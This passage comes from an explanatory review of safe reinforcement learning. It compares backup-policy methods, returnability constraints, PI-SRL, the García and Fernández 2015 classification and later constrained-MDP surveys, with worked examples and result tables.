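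Hans and colleagues then computed control policies from the collected data in two ways. One was dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation for the recorded transitions and treats an unknown state like its nearest known neighbour. The other was neural fitted Q-iteration, which trains a neural network to estimate the values. The average rewards were:

| Experiment | Dynamic programming | Neural fitted Q-iteration |
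|---|---|---|
| Given backup policy | 1.164 | 1.166 |
| Learnt backup policy | 1.132 | 1.166 |

The optimum is 1.166. The given controller ends up alternating between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45, which earns 0.725 per step. Exploration therefore produced a much better policy than this controller, which was used to protect the exploration.

The second agent explored a smaller area but had no accidents. Hans and colleagues attributed the reduced exploration to the short teaching run, which had produced a backup policy that was less safe than it could have been. When the backup policy recovers badly, the safety function rates more actions as unsafe, and the agent does not try them.

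This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was easy. BurnSim has only two state variables and is deterministic, so one trial of an action reveals everything about it. The safety function was a quadratic curve fitted to nearby data, with no estimate of its error. If it predicted a lowest reward of −0.9 and the true value was −1.1, the agent would take a fatal action without warning. Hans and colleagues listed error estimates, random transitions and high-dimensional problems as open questions, and had not yet tried the method on a real plant.

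### Do the earlier methods reduce to ordinary learning?

Hans and colleagues argued that earlier work on risk, including Heger's and Geibel's, reduces to standard reinforcement learning if the MDP is deterministic. This is true of Heger's criterion, because when no outcome is random, it ranks policies the same way ordinary Q-learning does.

The claim fails for error states. Suppose one path gives a reward of 10 and ends in an error state, while another gives 6 and ends at a harmless goal. Ordinary learning picks the first path. That path's risk ρ is 1, so any threshold ω below 1 rules it out, and Geibel's agent takes the second. The two methods agree only if the path with the highest reward is harmless.

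Hans and colleagues also complained, with better reason, that the earlier methods either assume known dynamics or tolerate undesirable states during exploration.

### Moldovan and Abbeel: being able to return

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) criticized Hans and colleagues for judging safety by a best estimate and ignoring how uncertain it was. They based their own definition of safety on ergodicity, the property that an agent can reach any state from any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. Standard exploration methods assume this property, but it does not hold when a mistake can be permanent, such as crashing a helicopter.

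Moldovan and Abbeel gave the agent a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy exists that brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the world.

They showed that one cannot average the possible worlds into a single model. Suppose that the only way out of a valley either always works or never works, and the agent considers both equally likely. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually. In reality, its chance of getting out is 50% however often it tries. Having a way back in every possible world is also not enough, because the agent may not know which way is right.

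Another of their examples concerns safe states, an idea Hans and colleagues relied on. Once the user accepts some risk, safety depends on the agent's whole policy. An action with a 10% chance of leading into a trap may be acceptable once, but an agent that repeats it forever is certain to be trapped.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They planned with the averaged model but subtracted a penalty for uncertainty at each step. In their grid worlds, a move either works or leaves the agent in place, and the penalty is 2p(1 − p) if the agent believes the move works with probability p. The penalty is 0.5 at p = 0.5, when the agent has no idea whether the move will work, and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. The agent first computes the best return policy and then the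 best exploration policy that meets the condition, repeating both calculations after every step.

For the main test, they simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. They measured how much exploration reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the height map.

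| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 0 (no constraint) | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A constraint based on the averaged model without the penalty did just as badly, even at δ = 0.98. This supports the objection to relying on best estimates, although all the results come from one map.

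Returnability does not cover every kind of damage, since a rover that breaks an instrument and then drives home still satisfies the definition. Moldovan and Abbeel noted that their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a safe set, but someone has to define that set in advance.

### PI-SRL: treating the unfamiliar as risky

García and Fernández took a simpler approach to uncertainty in their algorithm PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning). The agent stores examples of states and the actions to take in them. A new state counts as known, with risk 0, if it lies within a distance θ of a stored one. Otherwise it counts as unknown, with risk 1. The agent can therefore assess risk without a fatal reward or a previous accident.

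The agent first imitates a baseline policy, which must be safe but can be far from optimal. It then adds small random changes to the stored actions, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. When these changes lead the agent into an unknown state, the baseline policy takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The 2015 survey calls this use of prior knowledge teacher advice. The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, within 5% in the experiments.

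García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. In helicopter hovering, the baseline policy lost about 78,000 points per episode. At a medium σ, the agent reduced the average loss over 5,000 episodes to about 36,000 without crashing. At a higher σ, the loss fell to about 15,000, but some helicopters crashed. In car parking, the baseline earned 4.75 per trial. The best setting earned about 6.1, but the car collided in an average of 79 of 500 trials, or about 16%. That rate is too high to call the exploration safe, and a σ low enough to prevent collisions improved on the baseline only slightly.

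García and Fernández compared their PI-SRL algorithm with Geibel and Wysotzki's error-state method. In the helicopter task and the business simulator, PI-SRL at its high-risk setting had fewer failures and more reward than every version of the error-state method they tried. In pole balancing, even the low-risk setting beat the two more cautious versions on both measures. The error-state agents started from the same imitated policy but, by García and Fernández's account, had no baseline policy to take over in unfamiliar states. The comparison therefore shows the value of a backup policy at least as much as the value of the new definition of risk.

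Familiarity is only a rough guide to safety. A known state beside a wall has a risk of 0, even though a small random change can cause a collision there. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering, the agent collided repeatedly even at σ = 0, because the noise carried it outside the known states.

### Learned backup policies in recent work

Like Hans and colleagues' method, recent systems check whether the backup policy could recover after a given action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) first trained a backup policy that makes a robot arm dodge obstacles. When the arm later learns a task, a background simulation runs each proposed action followed by several steps of the backup policy. If the simulation shows a collision, the arm takes the backup action instead. This can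 still fail if the starting state is already unsafe, the simulation stops too early or the obstacles move unpredictably. For unpredictable obstacles, Kiemel and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability of a collision.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train the task policy and the backup policy together. In the version that does not learn a model of the environment, the risk of an action follows a rule much like the altered Bellman equation:

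risk(s,a) = expected value of max[ c, risk(s′, backup action) ]

The cost c is 1 if the next state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum of costs corresponds to taking the minimum of rewards. Hans and colleagues took the worst of the possible next states, but this rule averages over them, so its result is a probability. The backup policy takes over when this probability exceeds the risk allowed for the current step.

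If the transition probabilities are known, the safety guarantee holds from the first training step. Otherwise the guarantee depends on accurate estimates, which the agent can obtain only by trying actions whose risk it does not yet know. This brings back the problem of learning from accidents. One way to avoid it is to start with a reliable backup policy.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain a cautious backup policy from recorded data or a simulator before the agent starts. During exploration, their method adds the costs so far to a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's remaining costs, and switches to that policy before the total exceeds a budget. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's, the estimate includes a penalty where the learned model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget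 throughout learning. The proof assumes, among other things, that the backup policy is safe under every model consistent with the initial data. They also tested the method on real hardware.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) show in *SafeExplorer* how much safe exploration depends on the backup policy. They trained simulated walking robots with a recovery policy that took over whenever the robot left a safe region, which they enlarged as training progressed. HalfCheetah fell 255 times less often than with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, Ant 43 times less often and the four-legged Go1 21 times less often. These figures assume that the recovery policy has already been trained. On Ant, where that policy was weakest, 8.7% of its interventions still ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah.

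## The García and Fernández classification of 2015

By 2015, researchers had linked danger to low returns, variable returns, error states, fatal transitions, irreversible moves and unfamiliar states. García and Fernández saw no established way of organising this work, so they proposed one in their survey. They divided the methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that keep expected return as the goal but change how the agent explores.

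García and Fernández's definition of the field, quoted at the start, is looser than it looks. It refers to maximising expected return, yet they include Heger's work, whose agent does not do this. The definition also covers methods whose agents crash thousands of times in training, as long as the final policy is safe.

| Branch | Class | What the method does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Worst case over chance outcomes | Ranks policies by their lowest return | Heger's Q̂-learning |
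| Criterion | Worst case over models | Ranks policies by expected return under the least favourable model | Robust MDPs |
| Criterion | Risk-sensitive, exponential | Gives bad returns extra weight | Bidding agents for cautious companies |
| Criterion | Risk-sensitive, weighted sum | Subtracts a multiple of the risk from the value | Geibel and Wysotzki |
| Criterion | Constrained | Maximises value within set limits | Moldovan and Abbeel |
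| Criterion | Other | Uses measures from finance | Value at risk |
| Exploration | Initial knowledge | Starts from estimates or policies that already work | Helicopter controllers evolved from safe ones |
| Exploration | Demonstrations | Derives a policy from recorded examples | Helicopter aerobatics |
| Exploration | Teacher advice | Lets a human or a controller help during learning | PI-SRL |
| Exploration | Risk-directed exploration | Favours actions with a low estimated risk | Law's method |

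### What the agent optimises

Exponential methods choose the policy with the highest value of

(1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ] ≈ E(R) + (β/2) Var(R)

where the approximation holds for small β. A negative β penalises variation. This is the entropic risk measure from the first section, with β = −λ.

In Heger's example, where one run in 100 goes badly, the return of policy π has a variance of about 720. At β = −0.001, the variance-based approximation gives a score of 310.6, which matches the exact score. At β = −0.01, it gives 307.4, while the exact score is 300.7, because variance captures only part of the effect of a rare, large loss. García and Fernández raise the same objection to variance as a measure of risk, and add that it penalises unexpectedly high returns as much as unexpectedly low ones.

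Methods based on a weighted sum maximise E(R) − k · risk, where k sets how much the risk counts. The risk may be the variance of R, as in Markowitz's 1952 theory of investment portfolios, or the probability of reaching an error state.

Constrained methods maximise the expected return E(R) subject to limits of the form hᵢ(π) ≤ αᵢ, where hᵢ could be, for example, the variance of the return. García and Fernández also describe a constraint that requires the expected return to be at least α. This constraint doesn't change which final policy is best, because if any policy meets it, the one with the highest expected return does too. It matters only if it applies to every policy the agent tries while learning. The agent can then improve on a reasonably good policy without performing much worse along the way.

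The remaining criteria come mostly from finance. One is the Sharpe ratio, the expected return divided by its standard deviation. When Castro and colleagues tried it on a portfolio problem in 2012, the agent almost never bought an asset that might default. The ratio can favour very cautious policies. For example, an average gain of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 10, while an average gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 5 scores 2.

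### Chance outcomes and uncertain models

Heger's worst case covers everything that chance might do in a given MDP. A designer may also be unsure which MDP is the right one, because the transition probabilities come from limited or noisy data. The criterion is then

max over π of [ min over p in P of E(R) under π and p ]

where P is the set of models that the designer considers possible. The agent still averages over chance within each model, so a one-in-a-billion event has little influence unless one of the models makes it likely.

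Sester and Decker (2026), in *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a betting game. The agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads, then either bets $1 that the next throw will show more heads or fewer, or declines to bet. It loses the bet if the number stays the same. Under Heger's criterion, the agent would never bet, because every bet can lose.

Sester and Decker's agent considers two models, one with fair coins and one with coins that land heads 60% of the time. After a throw with six heads, a bet on fewer heads has a 62% chance of winning if the coins are fair but 37% if they are biased, so the agent declines. An ordinary agent trained on fair coins takes the bet.

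To learn such a policy, the agent needs a simulator for each model. At each step it finds the model that gives its chosen action the lowest expected result, draws the next state from that model, and makes an ordinary Q-learning update. Sester and Decker also trained a second robust agent, which considered probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows profits in dollars over 100,000 rounds.

| True probability of heads | Ordinary agent | Robust agent (0.5 or 0.6) | Robust agent (0.5 or 0.3) |
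|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −521 | −4,283 | 21,051 |
| 0.5 | 35,244 | 30,484 | 22,998 |
| 0.6 | 23,227 | 29,857 | 11,715 |

Each robust agent earns less than the ordinary agent when the coins are fair and more when they have the bias it was designed for. With the opposite bias, it does worse than the ordinary agent, because it is protected only against the models its designer listed.

### How the agent explores

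The second branch mostly relies on knowledge from outside the agent. Martín H. and Lope, who won the helicopter task at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, started an evolutionary algorithm with neural networks that copied safe controllers, and they allowed only slight changes to these networks. Starting this way reduces accidents but gives the agent no guidance in states that the original controllers never reached.

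Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher's demonstrations, used them to learn a model of the helicopter's dynamics, and computed a policy offline before testing it on the real helicopter. The policy can outperform the teacher, but its quality depends heavily on the demonstrations.

Teacher advice continues during learning. In Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asks for help when its highest and lowest value estimates for the available actions are close. This works badly in mazes, where nearly all moves have similar values because the agent can easily correct a wrong turn. In other methods, a human teacher decides when to step in. García and Fernández objected that the teacher has to watch constantly and may help in one situation but not in a very similar one.

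Rosenstein and Barto combined the two suggestions into a single action:

a = k · (agent's action) + (1 − k) · (teacher's action)

A lower k gives the teacher more control. The average of the teacher's and agent's suggestions can be dangerous even when both are safe. If the teacher would steer left around an obstacle and the agent right, the average may steer straight into it.

Risk-directed exploration uses a risk estimate that the agent learns itself. Gehring and Precup (2013) estimated how controllable each action is:

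C(s,a) ← C(s,a) − η [ |δ| + C(s,a) ]

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, so C settles near minus the average size of the error. The agent picks the action with the highest Q + wC. With w = 1, it would pick an action with a Q of 7 and an average error of 1, which scores 6, over one with a Q of 10 and an average error of 5, which scores 5. But an action that reliably destroys the robot becomes predictable, so C no longer penalizes it and only a low Q would deter the agent.

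### Immediate and long-term risk

García and Fernández concluded that most methods in the first branch aim at a safe final policy and pay little attention to safety during learning. They argued that avoiding disaster from the first step requires outside knowledge.

García and Fernández also distinguished immediate from long-term risk. An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states can react to immediate danger from the start of learning, but it may react too late to prevent a crash. An agent with a learned risk function, such as Geibel and Wysotzki's ρ, can turn away earlier, but only once the function is accurate.

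García and Fernández proposed that the agent hand control to a teacher when a state is unfamiliar or when the learned risk exceeds a threshold. Early in training, the check for unfamiliar states would provide most of the protection, and later the risk function would help the agent avoid danger. One version also includes the risk in the objective, while another keeps the ordinary objective and uses the risk only to guide exploration. Comparing the two versions would show whether the objective needs to include risk.

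They left this for future research and did not discuss a conflict between the two parts. A good teacher prevents accidents, but ρ rises above 0 only if accidents happen. The agent may therefore never learn which situations the teacher saved it from. It could learn about them from failures in a simulator or in recorded data. Goodall and Belardinelli's system, described in the previous section, is close to the proposal because its backup policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high.

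García and Fernández also wanted a measure of risk that works in any domain, and suggested using the familiarity of states, as their PI-SRL does. They admitted that the agent may turn to the teacher too late because PI-SRL switches suddenly from treating states as known to treating them as unknown. In PR-SRL, a 2013 successor, the probability of following the teacher rises gradually with the distance from known states.

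### Methods that fit several classes

Geibel and Wysotzki posed a constrained problem, but García and Fernández classified their method under weighted sums because it maximises ξQ − Q̄. The method uses this weighted sum only to find a policy that satisfies the constraint.

This choice affects the survey's conclusions. García and Fernández criticised constrained methods for tying risk to the return or its variance. A limit on error states does not do this, and neither does Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to go back to earlier states, which García and Fernández did classify as constrained. García and Fernández also objected that risk-sensitive methods distort the values and so lose the true long-term utility of an action. But Geibel and Wysotzki's agent keeps Q and Q̄ in separate tables, so the expected return of its current policy remains available.

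García and Fernández place Hans and colleagues' method under teacher advice, among the methods in which the agent asks for help, with the backup controller as the teacher. The label suits Hans and colleagues' first experiment, which used an existing controller. The backup policy in the second experiment was learned, and could equally be classified under worst-case criteria or under learning from recorded examples. García and Fernández also list as a drawback that methods of this kind detect short-term but not long-term risk, but Hans and colleagues' safety function can reject an action many steps before any damage would occur.

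García and Fernández conceded some of the overlap between their two branches. They wrote that the second branch, which covers exploration, includes the first, since an agent with a different goal also explores differently. They also accepted that constrained methods could belong to the exploration branch, because these methods still maximise expected return. Gehring and Precup's method would become a constrained method if the agent had to keep C above a fixed limit.

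### Two misleading formulas

The survey gives the error-state risk as the expected value of Σ γⁱ r̄ᵢ, where γ is a discount factor. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk is not discounted, and this formula belongs to a separate discounted risk that they also define. At γ = 0.9, an agent that is certain to enter an error state after 20 steps would have a risk of only 0.12 under this formula, which would satisfy the limit of 0.13 in their grid world.

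García and Fernández are also inconsistent about the sign of β. They first state that a positive β means risk aversion, then that the exponential criterion is risk-averse when β is negative. The second statement is correct when the agent maximises rewards, and it agrees with Geibel and Wysotzki. The first applies when the agent minimises costs, or when the formula subtracts β times the risk. A user who set β = 0.01 in the exponential formula to make an agent cautious would make it risk-seeking instead. In Heger's example, policy π would score 312.8, more than its average of 311, and the agent would prefer it to policy μ, which always returns 310.

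### What later surveys kept and changed

Since 2015, constrained methods have come to dominate the field. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, repeat the four criteria of 2015 but concentrate on constrained MDPs. Their summary of the 2015 scheme lists Geibel and Wysotzki's method under constrained criteria. The method fits best there, but García and Fernández had put it in a different category.

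Kushwaha and colleagues also separate safe reinforcement learning, which enforces explicit constraints, from robust reinforcement learning, which deals with uncertain models. Much of the worst-case class would then fall under robust reinforcement learning. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead treats robustness, safety constraints and exploration as three aspects of one task, and a designer will probably need all three.

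The 2015 survey came too early for constrained methods based on deep neural networks, such as constrained policy optimization (2017). Many of these methods adjust a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, while the agent learns:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (J − d) )

Here J is the policy's expected cost and d is the limit. If J is 30, d is 25 and η is 0.01, then λ rises by 0.05, which increases the penalty for each unit of cost. If J is below the limit, λ falls. λ plays the same role as 1/ξ in Geibel and Wysotzki's method, but it can rise or fall during training.

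These methods can handle much larger problems than the early ones. However, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list no theoretical safety guarantee for several of the best known, including constrained policy optimization and the Lagrangian version of PPO.

Wachi and colleagues divide the constrained class into seven formulations. The examples here, for a self-driving car, show how much they differ.

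| What the constraint limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | On average, at most two minutes of speeding per trip |
| Expected number of visits to unsafe states, discounted | On average, at most 0.1 moments off the road per trip, with later ones counting less |
| Probability of any visit to an unsafe state | The car leaves the road on at most 1% of trips |
| Expected cost at each step | At each moment, the average speed over all trips is at most 100 km/h |
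| Total cost in every run | Never more than two minutes of speeding on any trip |
| Cost at each step in every run | Never faster than 100 km/h |
| The same, with a changing limit | Never faster than the local speed limit |

Geibel and Wysotzki's constraint limits the probability of ever visiting an error state, but the formula that the 2015 survey printed for it corresponds to the discounted number of visits. Hans and colleagues require that no reward fall below τ. This is a fixed limit on every step, so their method also clearly belongs among the constrained methods.

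Wachi and colleagues also record whether each method guarantees safety during training or only after convergence. The two branches of the 2015 classification capture this distinction only roughly. Methods that limit a total cost usually aim for safety after convergence, while methods that apply a limit at every step more often try to guarantee it during training. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data, avoid danger during training because the agent takes no actions, but the finished policy may still be unsafe.

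Other surveys covered more methods or classified them differently. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, added methods from optimisation and active learning, where a single bad trial can break a machine. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided methods by whether the agent uses a model of the environment, and asked how much data an agent needs to find a safe policy. They also covered systems with several agents, where each has to consider the safety of the others. Kushwaha and colleagues regard multi-agent safety as a young area and take three of their five open problems from it.

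Control theory has also become more prominent. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers functions of the state that can help prove a system remains stable or inside a safe region. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has sections on barrier functions and on shields, which block unsafe actions before the agent takes them. Its chapter on safety has no separate sections on teacher advice or demonstrations, but the section on shields also covers recovery policies, which do a similar job to Hans and colleagues' backup controller.

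García and Fernández thought a common benchmark was difficult because risk has many meanings. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, expresses danger as a cost and uses five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground and leaving a permitted area. This makes constrained methods easier to compare. *CRAX* does not directly test whether an agent can still return home, which was Moldovan and Abbeel's concern.
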